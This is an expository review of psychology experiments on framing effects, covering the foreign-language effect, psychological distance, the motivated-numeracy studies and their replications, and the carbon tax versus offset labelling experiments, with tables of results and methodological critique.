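People who write out their reasons think harder because an experimenter tells them to, and they may also guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Reading a problem in a language learned at school also takes effort, but without any instruction to think. That effort might enlarge the framing effect by using up the attention a person needs to check a first impression, or shrink it by slowing the person down and dulling the feelings that a word like "die" arouses. Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) tested these predictions in *The Foreign-Language Effect* and found that the framing effect disappeared when people read the problem in a foreign language.

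### The same problem in two languages

Keysar and colleagues randomly assigned students to read a problem either in their native language or in one they had learned mainly in the classroom. One experiment used the disease problem with 600,000 lives at stake, and the others used 600,000 lost jobs instead. Each student saw only one wording of the problem. Students who read it in the foreign language translated it afterward, and the researchers excluded 14 whose command of the language was too weak.

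| Participants | Framing effect in native language | Framing effect in foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| 121 English speakers in the United States | 30 points | About 3 points (Japanese) |
| 144 Korean speakers | About 39 points | About −3 points (English) |
| 103 English speakers in Paris | About 32 points | About −6 points (French) |
| 56 English speakers in Chicago | Not tested | 4 points (Spanish) |

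The paper gives exact shares for only two of these groups. Among the students in the first row, 23 percent of those who read English gambled under gain wording and 53 percent under loss wording. Among those who read Spanish, the shares were 25 and 29 percent. The other figures are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming that equal numbers of people read each wording. Across the first three experiments, the framing effect differed significantly between languages (p < 0.001).

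On the same assumption, the Koreans who read English gambled 51 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording, which is also what random choice would produce. Keysar and colleagues therefore gave 28 more Spanish readers a version in which the sure option saved only 1,000 jobs and the gamble had a two-thirds chance of saving all of them. Only 14 percent took the sure option. If random choosers pick each option half the time, no more than 28 percent of these readers can have been choosing at random. That much random choice would cut the average framing effect for native speakers from 34 points to about 24, not to 4.

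The control shows that the students were reading, but not what they understood from the words. A student can tell from the numerals alone that 1,000 is a poor offer. The same student could compare 200,000 with a one-third chance of 600,000 and barely notice whether the sentence was about saving jobs or losing them.

### Smaller, but not gone

In *"Piensa" twice*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with Spanish speakers reading English and with Arabic speakers at the University of Haifa reading Hebrew. They also wrote a version in which a company stood to lose 600,000 euros.

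| Problem and participants | Gambled in native language, gain / loss | Effect | Gambled in foreign language, gain / loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, 247 Spanish speakers | 32% / 66% | 34 points | 33% / 50% | 17 points |
| Disease, 129 Arabic speakers | 24% / 57% | 33 points | 27% / 37% | 10 points |
| Company money, 280 Spanish speakers | 29% / 44% | 15 points | 33% / 39% | 6 points |

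Across the three problems combined, the framing effect was 26 points in the native language and 11 in the foreign one. The 15-point reduction has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the data barely rule out no reduction. That margin is also too narrow, because everyone in a classroom of about 50 in the Spanish samples read the same language, so the comparison between languages rests on a few classes that may have differed in other ways. A two-page correction, *Corrigendum to "Piensa" twice*, appeared in 2015, and the figures above are from the original article.

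The two sets of results conflict less than their summaries suggest. The four foreign-language groups in the 2012 paper had 247 members in total and showed an average effect of about zero, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so an effect of 11 points is consistent with both papers. Using a foreign language probably reduces the framing effect on the disease problem without eliminating it.

Two meta-analyses have since combined the wider literature, but most of the experiments they cover are not about framing. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, found 47 experiments, 38 on moral dilemmas and only nine on risk, and concluded that a foreign language changes choices in both areas. A meta-analysis published the following year pooled 91 experiments with 13,886 people, about four-fifths of them on moral dilemmas. The most common dilemma asks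 whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Refusing to push him counted as the emotional choice, as did gambling when the options were worded as losses. The odds of making the less emotional choice were 1.34 times as high in a foreign language, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 1.6. If half of people made the emotional choice in their native language, about 43 percent would make it in a foreign language.

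This figure can't be converted into a reduction in the framing effect, because for risky choices the analysis used only answers given under loss wording. A group that came to prefer the sure option under both wordings would count as less biased. The English speakers in Paris showed roughly this pattern, as a large share of them chose the sure option in French under either wording. The underlying table also contains errors, such as listing 80 foreign-language readers for the loss version of the company problem, when Costa and colleagues had 70.

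Selective publication may also have inflated the estimate. The analysts included only peer-reviewed articles, and their sample contained no small studies with null or reversed results, the kind that tends to go unpublished. Their formal test for this bias was not significant, but they reported no corrected estimate, so it is safer to treat 1.34 as an upper figure than as a best guess. They also calculated that most similar future experiments should fall between 0.29 and 6.11, which means a new study could easily find no effect or the opposite one.

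### Whether fluency matters

If a foreign language works by being unfamiliar, fluent speakers should show less of an effect. Results from Swedes fit this prediction, but a result from Italians does not. Swedes were the largest sample among the disease-problem experiments in the 91-experiment analysis, and 72 percent of them gambled under loss wording whether they read Swedish or English. With French, which Swedes rated themselves as speaking less well, the share fell from 71 percent in Swedish to 52 percent in French. The Italians had spoken Venetian, a regional language, since childhood and rated their command of it at 9.2 out of 10, yet only 36 percent of them gambled when they heard the problem in Venetian, compared with 64 percent in Italian.

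Neither meta-analysis found that proficiency changed the size of the effect, although Circi and colleagues could test this only for moral dilemmas. In those dilemmas, similarity between a person's two languages did change the size of the effect. The larger analysis estimated a smaller effect in more fluent speakers, but too imprecisely to rule out a larger one. Most of the original studies had people rate their own ability, on scales that differed between studies. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), a meta-analysis of footbridge dilemmas, did find a relationship with proficiency: more proficient speakers were less likely to sacrifice the one person. The researchers attributed this to stronger emotional attachment to the language, not to better comprehension.

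### Feeling less, thinking more or taking in less

Keysar and colleagues think the most important explanation is a weaker emotional response. People's skin reacts less to swear words and reprimands in a foreign language, even when they fully understand the words. In another experiment, 54 students each received $15 and could bet a dollar at a time on a coin toss that would turn it into $2.50 or nothing. The students took 71 percent of the bets in Spanish and 54 percent in English, their native language. The researchers took this as a sign that using a foreign language reduces loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

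Reduced loss aversion would not explain a smaller framing effect in the disease problem, however, because in prospect theory the extra weight on losses applies equally to both options in the loss frame and cancels out. The effect would shrink only if the value curve became straighter, so that 400 deaths felt closer to twice as bad as 200. A less emotional reader might well react that way, but the betting experiment doesn't test this.

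Other evidence on the emotional explanation is mixed. The explanation predicts that biases involving little emotion will persist in a foreign language. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* (Vives, Aparici and Costa, 2018) reports that they did in six studies, which covered judging a decision by its outcome and judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype. Against the explanation, Italian and Venetian aroused similar emotional responses in the people who chose differently in the two languages.

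A foreign language may reduce framing effects by making people think more slowly and carefully. If so, people should also do better in a foreign language on problems with right answers. Costa and colleagues found no difference between languages on the CRT. Another team found no difference on the CRT or a numeracy test, and its Bayesian analysis supported the absence of an effect. A replication that used a Bayesian calculation to plan its sample found that a second language did not reduce the illusion of causality, in which people see a cause where there is only coincidence.

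People could be thinking more carefully in a foreign language despite these null results, because the puzzles are also harder to read and that could cancel the benefit. But the disease problem is harder to read too, and there people supposedly have enough capacity left to overcome the frame. It would be odd for careful thought to help on that problem, which has no correct option, but never on the puzzles, where its benefit could be measured.

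The remaining possibility is that people who plainly grasp the facts in a foreign language take in less of the tone that "saved" and "die" add to the same numbers. The Arabic speakers studied at university in Hebrew, yet their framing effect was 10 points in Hebrew and 33 in Arabic. On the problem about losing a theater ticket or the same sum in cash, Spanish speakers showed a gap of 19 points in Spanish and 20 in English, so they must have understood what had been lost.

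An experiment by Korn, Heekeren and Oganian (2018) supports this reading. They gave 485 people online a series of framed money gambles with very little text, unlike the disease problem. The gambles produced a robust framing effect, and neither using a foreign language nor switching between languages changed it. If a foreign language made people more deliberate, it should have reduced the effect here too. But an emotional explanation fits the result almost as well, because small sums of money are less moving than an epidemic. It is also hard in principle to separate weaker feeling from weaker uptake of tone, because the feeling in these problems comes from the words.

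Writing about moral dilemmas in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, Dias Costa (2026) argues that the effort of processing a foreign language, together with a reduced ability to express oneself in it, pushes people toward simply counting outcomes. Their choices would then look more rational because they had weighed fewer considerations. In the disease problem, this would mean that readers compare the numbers and ignore the rest of the sentence.

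### Far away, later or for someone else

Psychologists have tried to produce a similar detachment by making the problem seem more remote. They use "psychological distance" to mean how far an event seems from the person judging it, whether in space, time or probability, or because it concerns other people.

Xu and Huang (2022), in *The Influence of Trait Emotion and Spatial Distance on Risky Choice*, gave 160 Chinese undergraduates a version of the disease problem about biochemical weapons. The threatened city was either 200 or 2,000 kilometers away, and each student saw one distance and one wording. The usual framing effect appeared at 200 kilometers. It disappeared at 2,000 kilometers because students who read the gain wording gambled more often than those at 200 kilometers (p = 0.02), by roughly 25 percentage points, as inferred from the test statistic. Distance made no detectable difference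 under the loss wording, where most students gambled at either distance.

Distance reduced the framing effect because it led most people to choose the gamble under both wordings. Xu and Huang explain this with construal level theory, which holds that people think about remote events more abstractly and care more about how good an outcome would be than about how likely it is. That would favor the gamble, which offers a chance of saving everyone. This explanation gives no reason to think that the students had compared the two descriptions or worked out the part of the outcome that each left unstated.

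The evidence is also limited, with about 40 students in each group. The article's discussion section reports an overall effect of distance on risk-taking that its results section does not support. The article also labels some negative numbers as odds ratios, which cannot be negative. These numbers are probably regression coefficients.

Other studies reviewed by Xu and Huang conflict on whether distance strengthens or weakens framing effects. McElroy and Mascari reported in 2007 that the effect was larger when a problem was set further in the future, and a 2009 Chinese study found the same. A 2013 study that varied all four kinds of distance also found larger effects for remote problems. In 2015, however, Raue and colleagues found that framing effects weakened or vanished as distance grew.

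Distance should weaken framing effects if they depend on an emotional reaction. But if they depend on a simple contrast between saving some people and saving none, as fuzzy-trace theory holds, distance should strengthen them by making people think more abstractly. It may do both, and the relative size of the two effects may depend on the problem.

Choosing for others gives a somewhat clearer pattern. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that people deciding for someone else were less cautious under gain wording and less inclined to gamble under loss wording than people deciding for themselves. That same year, Sun and colleagues found that greater social distance made people more neutral toward risk under gain wording. In Zhang's study, unlike the one about the distant city, choices under both wordings shifted toward each other, closer to those of a person indifferent between equal options.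 But this kind of distance has limits as a remedy, since the disease problem already asks people to decide the fate of 600 strangers and still produced a 50-point effect in 1981.

### Reflection or a weaker hold

The smaller framing effects in these experiments are better evidence that people reacted less to the wording than that they reflected. Reflection should also help with other problems, but using a foreign language has not improved answers on reasoning tests. People who reflect should keep the same preference when they see the other wording, but Keysar, Costa, and Xu and Huang all showed each person only one wording, so they did not test this. Reflection also should not depend on how much text the problem contains.

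The distinction matters in practice because a reader who no longer responds to a word's tone is not misled by it, but also misses any information it carries. Sher and McKenzie showed that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions can carry such information. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review chapter, similarly reports that using a foreign language reduces emotional biases and leads to better outcomes in some settings, but makes people less sensitive to social norms and leads to worse outcomes in others.

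## Reflective partisans: the motivated numeracy experiment and its replications

On political topics, unlike in the disease problem, most people know which answer their own side would give. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017; circulated since 2013) asked Americans what a table about gun control showed. Answers split along party lines, and the split was wider among people who were good with numbers, a pattern the researchers called motivated numeracy. If the effect is real, political identity can turn the skills that should protect people from a misleading first impression into a source of disagreement. Larger studies since then have mostly failed to find it.

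### One table, four sets of labels

Kahan and colleagues tested 1,111 American adults online in the spring of 2013. Each person read about a single study and its results. In one version, medical researchers had given a new skin cream to some patients with rashes and not to others, and two weeks later counted how many in each group had got better or worse.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
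| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who did not. Among users, 75 / (223 + 75) = 25 percent got worse, compared with 21 / (107 + 21) = 16 percent of non-users. The groups differ in size, so the right comparison is between these proportions. The researchers chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would wrongly make the cream look successful. One is to notice that far more users got better than got worse, and the other is to compare the 223 users who got better with the 107 non-users who did.

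A second version swapped the column headings, so that the same numbers showed that the cream worked. The other two versions were about cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public. In one, the numbers showed that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban, and in the other, they showed that it was more likely to fall.

Participants also answered nine numeracy questions, including the three original CRT puzzles, and got an average of 3.7 right. Overall, 59 percent misread the table. Among those who answered at least seven numeracy questions correctly, 75 percent correctly read the table about skin cream, but only 57 percent correctly read the one about guns.

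Party made no meaningful difference in how people read the skin-cream table. For the gun table, Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more accurate people were when the correct answer favored their party than when it went against it. This partisan gap was 25 percentage points (±10) for people who answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points (±14) for people who answered seven correctly. The 20-point increase is the motivated numeracy effect. Its margin of error is 16 points, so the true increase could be as small as 4.

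The next table shows how many points of accuracy a person gained by having seven correct numeracy answers instead of three.

| Reader of the gun table | Right answer suits their party | Right answer goes against their party |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republican | +21 (±16) | +3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrat | +32 (±20) | +11 (±20) |

Numeracy widened the gap because it improved accuracy mostly when the right answer was welcome. It did not make either group less accurate, and the margins of error in the last column are wide enough that it may have helped there too.

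### Checking only unwelcome answers

Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to identity-protective reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in ways that keep a person in agreement with their group. One citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but that citizen can lose the trust of friends and coworkers by holding an opinion they reject. It can therefore be rational for each person to reach the group's conclusion, even though a society where everyone does this will struggle to agree on facts.

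The first impression of the table was always wrong, so it was unwelcome exactly when the right answer suited the reader's party. A liberal who glances at the numbers and concludes that crime fell after the ban has no reason to look further, however good she is at arithmetic. If her first impression is that crime rose, she looks for a mistake, and she will find it if she can compare the proportions.

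When the correct answer fit their party's position, less numerate partisans did much worse than numerate ones. The researchers considered whether partisans were simply giving their party's answer without reading the table, but if so, the two groups would have done equally well.

However, numerate people need not be any more partisan than others to produce this result. They may check their first impressions just as selectively but succeed more often when they do. Suppose that everyone checks an unwelcome first impression 80 percent of the time and a welcome one 40 percent of the time. Numerate people who check find the right answer 75 percent of the time, and less numerate people 30 percent. When the right answer suits their party, the numerate group will be correct 60 percent of the time and the less numerate group 24 percent. When it doesn't, they will be correct 30 and 12 percent of the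 time. The partisan gap is therefore 30 points for the numerate group and 12 points for the other.

The experiment also differs from a test of equivalence framing, because changing "rash" to "crime" changes the subject and swapping the column headings changes the facts. Unlike the disease problem, the table has a right answer, so the experiment measures errors in reading data. This may explain why numeracy helped so much with the skin cream but not with the accountants' choices under gain and loss wording. The gun-control result also raises the possibility that people use a relevant skill only when a label gives them a motive.

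### The first failed replication and the reply

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's reasoning was politically biased in general, but did not find more bias in more numerate people. They reported this as a failure to replicate the original effect.

Kahan and Peters replied in a paper the same year. They argued that the study had too little statistical power to support the claim, and they reported positive results from a replication of their own. The paper's abstract appears in *Key Insight*, a post by Brandt (2017) on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project. According to Brandt, Ballarini and Sloman tested 66 students, of whom about 1 percent were conservative, and gave each student several problems, whereas Kahan and colleagues had given each person one.

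In emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Sloman conceded that a larger sample with more conservatives would have been better. He still defended the conclusion because each student had solved more problems and the results went in the opposite direction to Kahan's. Extra problems mainly help with comparisons between problems, and they cannot show how numerate and less numerate conservatives differ when the sample contains about one conservative. Kahan and Peters were right that the study could not settle the question, but after their defense the original finding still rested on the original team's own data.

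The same experiment produced a more useful result about deliberation. Ballarini and Sloman made students consider competing interpretations of the data, and Brandt reports that the more numerate students were more likely to revise their answers in response. This resembles the earlier experiments in which people listed the disadvantages of an option before choosing. The sample weakens this result as much as it weakens the replication.

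### The larger replications

Three later studies had more people and published their plans, two of them in advance. Persson and colleagues (2021) tested 3,000 people, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, published their plan after collecting 429 of their 1,000 responses. The key estimate is the interaction between numeracy and partisan match, meaning how much more numeracy helps when the right answer suits the participant's party.

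| Study | Participants | Interaction between numeracy and partisan match |
|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 US adults | +20 points (±16) between three and seven correct numeracy answers |
| Persson and colleagues | 3,000 | No general interaction, according to Yu and Opfer |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 US adults, probability sample | 0.002, or 0.2 points (p = 0.94) |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 US online workers | Not significant (p = 0.234) |

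Stagnaro and colleagues ran the strongest study because they answered Kahan's main objection to earlier failed replications, that small convenience samples do not represent ordinary Americans. They recruited from a panel that draws its members at random from the US population, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They kept the original numbers in the table and covered gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

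People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their party. Numeracy improved accuracy about as much when the answer was welcome (0.111) as when it was unwelcome (0.110). These coefficients appear to be per standard deviation of numeracy. Kahan's two groups of readers were about 1.9 standard deviations apart in numeracy, so the original estimate of 20 points is about 10 points per standard deviation, with a margin of error of about 8. The later estimate is 0.2 points, with a margin of about 4 for a sample of this size. The two results are compatible only if the true effect is between about 2 and 4 points, well below the original estimate.

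The gun-control results alone went slightly the other way. Less numerate people were 19 points more accurate when the right answer suited their party, compared with 2 points for more numerate people, although the interaction was not significant (p = 0.089). Only the taxation results resembled the original finding, and that interaction was not significant either (p = 0.069). These were two of five issues and their results pointed in opposite directions, so there is little reason to read much into either.

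A partisan gap that stays the same at every level of numeracy also counts against the account in which people check only unwelcome answers. If that account were right, the gap would grow with numeracy, because more numerate people are more likely to check successfully. A constant gap looks more like people adding a small general lean toward their party's answer to whatever they work out from the table.

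Yu and Opfer had a less representative sample, and their participants averaged 50 percent correct, about what guessing would give. When they analyzed the two gun-control versions separately, one interaction was significant, but in the direction opposite to the one motivated numeracy predicts. Numeracy helped conservatives less than liberals when the data showed that a ban increased crime, the answer that suits conservatives. Their Bayesian analysis found weak evidence for some interaction (Bayes factor 1.66), so their data do not rule the effect out.

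They also showed some people the same data as shaded lines of equal length instead of a table. Accuracy was 56 percent with the lines and 43 percent with the table, and the lines helped about as much with skin cream as with guns. The lines removed the misleading difference in group size. Tversky and Kahneman's participants similarly chose well once they saw the sums already done. The improvement came from the presentation, without any instruction to think.

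Earlier replication attempts were also mostly negative. Stagnaro and colleagues list one successful independent replication, in an Australian sample, along with six failures and three mixed results. They count Persson's study as mixed, while Yu and Opfer count it as a failure. The six failures include Ballarini and Sloman's, so the count exaggerates the evidence against the effect, and the 2023 study deserves more weight than the count.

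### Prior beliefs or group loyalty

Even if motivated numeracy were reliable, group loyalty might not be the cause. People also have beliefs about whether gun bans work, and a reasonable person uses beliefs to judge whether a surprising result is a mistake. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a study would find less crime in cities with a ban, and knows that her first reading of a table is right 70 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that she has misread it:

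- **The table seems to show less crime:** (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 10 percent.
- **The table seems to show more crime:** (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 percent.

Looking again makes sense in the second case and is probably a waste of time in the first. The reverse holds for someone who believes the opposite about gun bans. Because beliefs about gun control differ by party, people who care only about the facts would still show a partisan gap, and the gap would be larger among those who can find the mistake when they look.

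One of the original results fits this explanation well. People with average political views were 26 points (±12) more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that a ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggested that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to fail, which would explain the result by people's expectations rather than their party.

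Participants had to report what the study showed, not what they concluded about gun control, so prior beliefs cannot excuse a wrong answer. But the evidence in the table is fairly weak, because the difference between 25 and 16 percent is only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.05). A numerate person with firm views could reasonably keep them almost unchanged after seeing the table, and might confuse what the study showed with what they concluded about gun control.

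Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effects of party and prior belief by asking people for their position on the issue before showing them the table. With both in the analysis, people were 8.1 points more accurate if the right answer suited their party and 6.1 points more accurate if it matched their belief. Both seem to matter, but numeracy did not significantly strengthen either effect (p = 0.55 for party, p = 0.80 for belief). Because a brief question measures belief imperfectly, the party estimate may still include some of the influence of belief.

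Yu and Opfer reached a different conclusion in an unplanned analysis. Numeracy improved accuracy more when the data agreed with a person's prior beliefs, for both skin cream and gun control. No party has a position on skin cream, so if the finding is right, motivated numeracy concerns beliefs in general. Oddly, though, more numerate people were *less* accurate whenever the right answer was that crime or rashes had decreased. Yu and Opfer also asked participants what they thought of an unfamiliar cream just before showing them the data, and the question itself may have produced opinions they did not already hold. The larger study by Stagnaro and colleagues did not find that numeracy helped more when the data agreed with prior beliefs, and its result is safer to rely on.

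Another design removes the influence of prior beliefs by giving each person news that is equally surprising in either direction. In *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020), people first estimated their own performance on a task by giving the value they thought equally likely to be too high or too low (their median belief). They then received a message that the true answer was above or below it and judged how likely the message was to be true. Someone who cares only about accuracy should trust both messages equally, because both fit their beliefs equally well. Any difference in trust indicates a wish to believe one of them. Men trusted good news about their performance more than women did, and women trusted bad news more than men did.

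*The Fake News Effect* (2020) found that differences between people's trust in pro-Republican and pro-Democratic news explained 13 percent of the variation in their beliefs on politicized questions, while age, gender, race, education, income, religion and home state together explained 7 percent. This is good evidence that motives influence political judgment. The result doesn't show whether motives influence reflective people more, but researchers could test this by adding a measure of numeracy or reflection to the same design. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) examine this question for analytic thinking and changes in political belief.

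### Identity in the wording of a single issue

Reflective people may respond more strongly than others when a description of an issue matches their political identity, and this is the possibility most relevant to framing. The table experiments do not test it, because they measure whether people can read data correctly. A suitable test would describe one policy in two equivalent ways, one of which appeals to a particular party, and compare how much the wording sways more and less reflective members of that party. Republicans and Democrats can react differently to a word such as "tax", but that doesn't show that reflection enlarges the difference.

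Kahan and colleagues describe the closest result, from a 2013 experiment by Kahan. People with higher CRT scores were more inclined to accept evidence that suited their political outlook and reject evidence that did not. The evidence contained no numbers, and its political implications were easy to miss. The researchers suggest that reflective people were more likely to notice those implications and then judged the evidence in line with their politics. If they are right, reflective readers might also be quicker to notice when a label signals a political side. But the experiment varied the evidence people judged and did not compare two wordings of one policy.

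Surveys provide weaker support. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that religious disagreement over evolution was greater among Americans with higher CRT scores, and that political disagreement over climate change was greater among those with higher scores for actively open-minded thinking. Opinions like these form over many years, and thoughtful people on each side may have learned more of their side's arguments, so the division need not come from how they respond to any particular description. The project also reports that people who are more curious about science engage more openly with information that conflicts with their politics, so different thinking habits may have different effects.

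The failure to replicate motivated numeracy leaves open how reflection affects partisans' responses to wording. The table task has a right answer, so numeracy improves accuracy, and that benefit could hide a small tendency to favor one's own side. When two descriptions of a policy are equivalent, neither is more correct. A reflective person who notices that one of them sounds like her own party might follow that signal or discount it, and the table experiments provide little evidence about which she would do.

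## Setting the order of people's thoughts: the carbon tax and carbon offset experiment

The psychologists David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber tested how members of different parties respond to wording by calling the same surcharge either a carbon tax or a carbon offset. In experiments with 898 Americans, the label changed the choices of Republicans and independents but had no detectable effect on Democrats. The researchers recorded the reasons people thought of, and in the last experiment told people which side to consider first, but they did not measure how reflective anyone was.

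### One surcharge, two names

The surcharge would fund alternative energy or the removal of carbon dioxide. In the first experiment, 245 people chose between two identical products, one of which cost more because it included the surcharge. The products were gasoline, flights, electricity and computers. A flight from New York to Los Angeles, for example, cost $345, or $352 with the tax or offset. In the second experiment, 337 people made one choice between airline tickets. The table shows how many chose the more expensive option.

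| Party | Experiment 1, offset / tax | Label effect | Experiment 2, offset / tax | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% / 50% | 6 points | 64% / 62% | 2 points |
| Independents | 49% / 28% | 21 points | 63% / 37% | 26 points |
| Republicans | 53% / 13% | 40 points | 58% / 26% | 32 points |

The parties hardly differed when the surcharge was called an offset, but disagreed when it was called a tax. The first experiment was flawed because the sentence explaining the surcharge's purpose changed along with the label. The second changed only the label and produced the same pattern. Its result for Democrats is based on about 131 people, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so the label may have had some effect on them too.

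The choices were hypothetical, which probably made people of all parties more willing to pay. Republicans might also have reasonably inferred from the word "tax" that the surcharge was compulsory and went to the government, as is usual for taxes, although the first experiment's description said that it might or might not be mandatory. The choices alone cannot show whether Republicans avoided the tax out of loyalty to their side, as identity-protective reasoning would predict, or because the word brought more objections to mind.

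### Why the first question matters

Hardisty and his colleagues explained the result with query theory, which Johnson had developed with two other researchers to explain why owners value an object more than buyers do. Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, set out its four assumptions:

1. People break a choice into questions, such as "Why should I pay more for the greener ticket?" and "Why should I take the cheaper one?"
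2. They ask the questions one at a time, and the situation influences which comes first. People may start with the option they already have, or with the one that sounds more attractive.
3. The first question produces more reasons than the second. People who recall some items from a memorized list find the rest harder to recall, which psychologists call output interference, and the theory holds that the same happens with reasons.
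4. The balance of reasons determines the choice.

On this account, most people who read "offset" start by asking why they should choose the greener ticket, while Republicans who read "tax" start by asking why they should choose the cheaper one. When they then consider the other ticket, they have trouble thinking of many reasons to choose it.

To test this, the researchers asked people in the second experiment to type every thought they had about the tickets, positive or negative, before choosing one. They listed 2.7 thoughts on average. After choosing, they marked each thought as supporting the greener ticket, the cheaper ticket or neither. The researchers then calculated two scores.

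The first score measures order as 2 × (C − G) / n, where C is the median position of the thoughts supporting the cheaper ticket, G is the median position of those supporting the greener one, and n is the number of thoughts. It is 1 if every thought for the greener ticket came first and −1 if every thought for the cheaper one did. The second score measures balance as the number of thoughts for the greener ticket minus the number for the cheaper one. Someone who lists one reason for the cheaper ticket and then two for the greener one has an order score of 2 × (1 − 2.5) / 3 = −1 and a balance score of +1.

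Under the tax label, Republicans tended to think first of reasons for the cheaper ticket and listed more of them, while Democrats did the same for the greener ticket. Under the offset label, the parties did not differ significantly in either the order or the balance of their reasons. People who thought of reasons for the greener ticket earlier also tended to list more of them (a correlation of 0.68), and order and balance together accounted for about half the variation in choices.

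The scores explained less of the party difference. Controlling for both scores reduced the effect of party under the tax label by a little over a quarter, from a coefficient of 0.82 to 0.59. Most of the difference therefore came from something the lists did not capture, though the lists were a crude measure, with fewer than three thoughts per person.

People might also have made up their minds first and then typed reasons to justify the decision. Weber and her colleagues tried to rule this out in a study of choices between a gift certificate now and a larger one later. After choosing, people judged whether each of a series of short statements was a reason someone had given for a decision like theirs. They were quicker to recognize reasons for the option their situation made the starting point, as the theory predicts. They had not listed any thoughts, so the result cannot come from a wish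 to look consistent in what they wrote. However, only about 45 people did the task.

In the second carbon experiment, Republicans wrote down both positive and negative thoughts before choosing, yet the label still shifted their choices by 32 points. Writing down both kinds of thoughts therefore does not by itself prevent a label from influencing people. Query theory may explain why listing advantages and disadvantages had such uneven results in the medical experiments. People who can start their list with either may start with whichever the wording suggests.

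### Republicans who would not start with the tax

In the third experiment, the researchers told half of 316 people to list reasons for the greener ticket first and the other half to list reasons for the cheaper one first. They expected that everyone except Republicans who saw the word "tax" would naturally start with the greener ticket. When people followed their natural order, party again predicted choices under the tax label but not under the offset label. When people followed the opposite order, party did not predict choices under either label.

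However, according to BPS Research Digest's *How framing affects our thought processes* (2010), 54 percent of the Republicans who saw the tax label and were asked to start with reasons for paying it did not comply. Many of them went straight to arguments against the tax. All the Republicans who were asked to start with the cheaper ticket did so.

The main results cover only people who followed instructions, which creates a selection problem. A Republican who can easily think of reasons to pay a carbon tax is more likely to list them first, and is also more likely to buy the taxed ticket regardless of the order. In the second experiment, 26 percent of Republicans chose the taxed ticket without any instruction about order. If all the Republicans who would have done so in the third experiment were among the 46 percent who complied, then 26 / 46, or 57 percent, of the compliers would have chosen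 it. That is nearly the same as the 58 percent of Republicans who chose the offset ticket in the second experiment, so the label effect would seem to disappear even if the order of reasons had changed nobody's mind.

Weaker selection than in this extreme case would also distort the result. If 80 percent of the willing payers and 34 percent of everyone else complied, 45 percent of the compliers would choose the taxed ticket. The group was also very small. If a quarter of the participants were Republicans, as in the first experiment, about 20 Republicans would have seen the tax label with the instruction to start with the greener ticket, and about nine would have complied.

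A fair comparison would include everyone who received each instruction, whether or not they followed it. When the researchers added the people who had ignored instructions, even the ordinary party difference under the tax label weakened, to p = 0.06 on a one-sided test. The experiment fits the claim that the order of reasons causes the label effect, but it is weak evidence that prescribing an order would remove the effect among Republicans in general. It better supports the conclusion that people who react most strongly to a label are the least willing to begin with reasons for the other side.

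### Choices that change with the order alone

Two other sets of experiments show the effect of a prescribed order more clearly. In a second experiment on gift certificates, Weber and colleagues told half of 112 people that they could have $50 now or wait three months for more. They told the rest that they would get $75 in three months but could take less now. People usually demand more to wait than they will give up to get something sooner. Everyone listed reasons for taking the money now and reasons for waiting, in an order the researchers chose.

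The table shows the average discount factor, which is what a dollar due in a year is worth to a person today. A value of 1 means the person does not mind waiting.

| Starting point | Reasons for taking it now came first | Reasons for waiting came first |
|---|---|---|
| $50 now, with the option to wait | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| $75 in three months, with the option to take less now | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Each row compares people who faced the same choice and differed only in which reasons they listed first. Starting with reasons for waiting raised the discount factor by 0.13 in one row and 0.15 in the other. The average increase of 0.14 has a margin of error of about 0.11, judging by the published tests. People who already had the $50 wanted roughly $69 to wait if they started with reasons for taking it now, and $62 if they started with reasons for waiting.

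The researchers concluded that reversing the natural order eliminated the difference between the two starting points. They compared people who had $50 and first listed reasons for waiting (0.41) with people who were due $75 and first listed reasons for taking it now (0.48). The values were close because the order pushed each group in the opposite direction from its starting point. When both groups used the same order, the starting point still made a difference of about 0.2. *Asymmetric discounting of gains and losses* (2011) also reports that reversing the order eliminated a pattern in how people discount future gains and losses.

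A larger experiment used the disease problem, with 720 lives at stake instead of 600. Participants listed either their reasons for the sure option first or their reasons for the gamble first. The researchers had 534 participants after excluding people who failed an attention check. The shares in the next table are approximate because they are calculated from the published regression results.

| Reasons listed first | Chose the sure option, gain wording | Chose the sure option, loss wording | Framing effect |
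|---|---|---|---|
| For the sure option | 76% | 49% | 27 points |
| For the gamble | 66% | 36% | 30 points |

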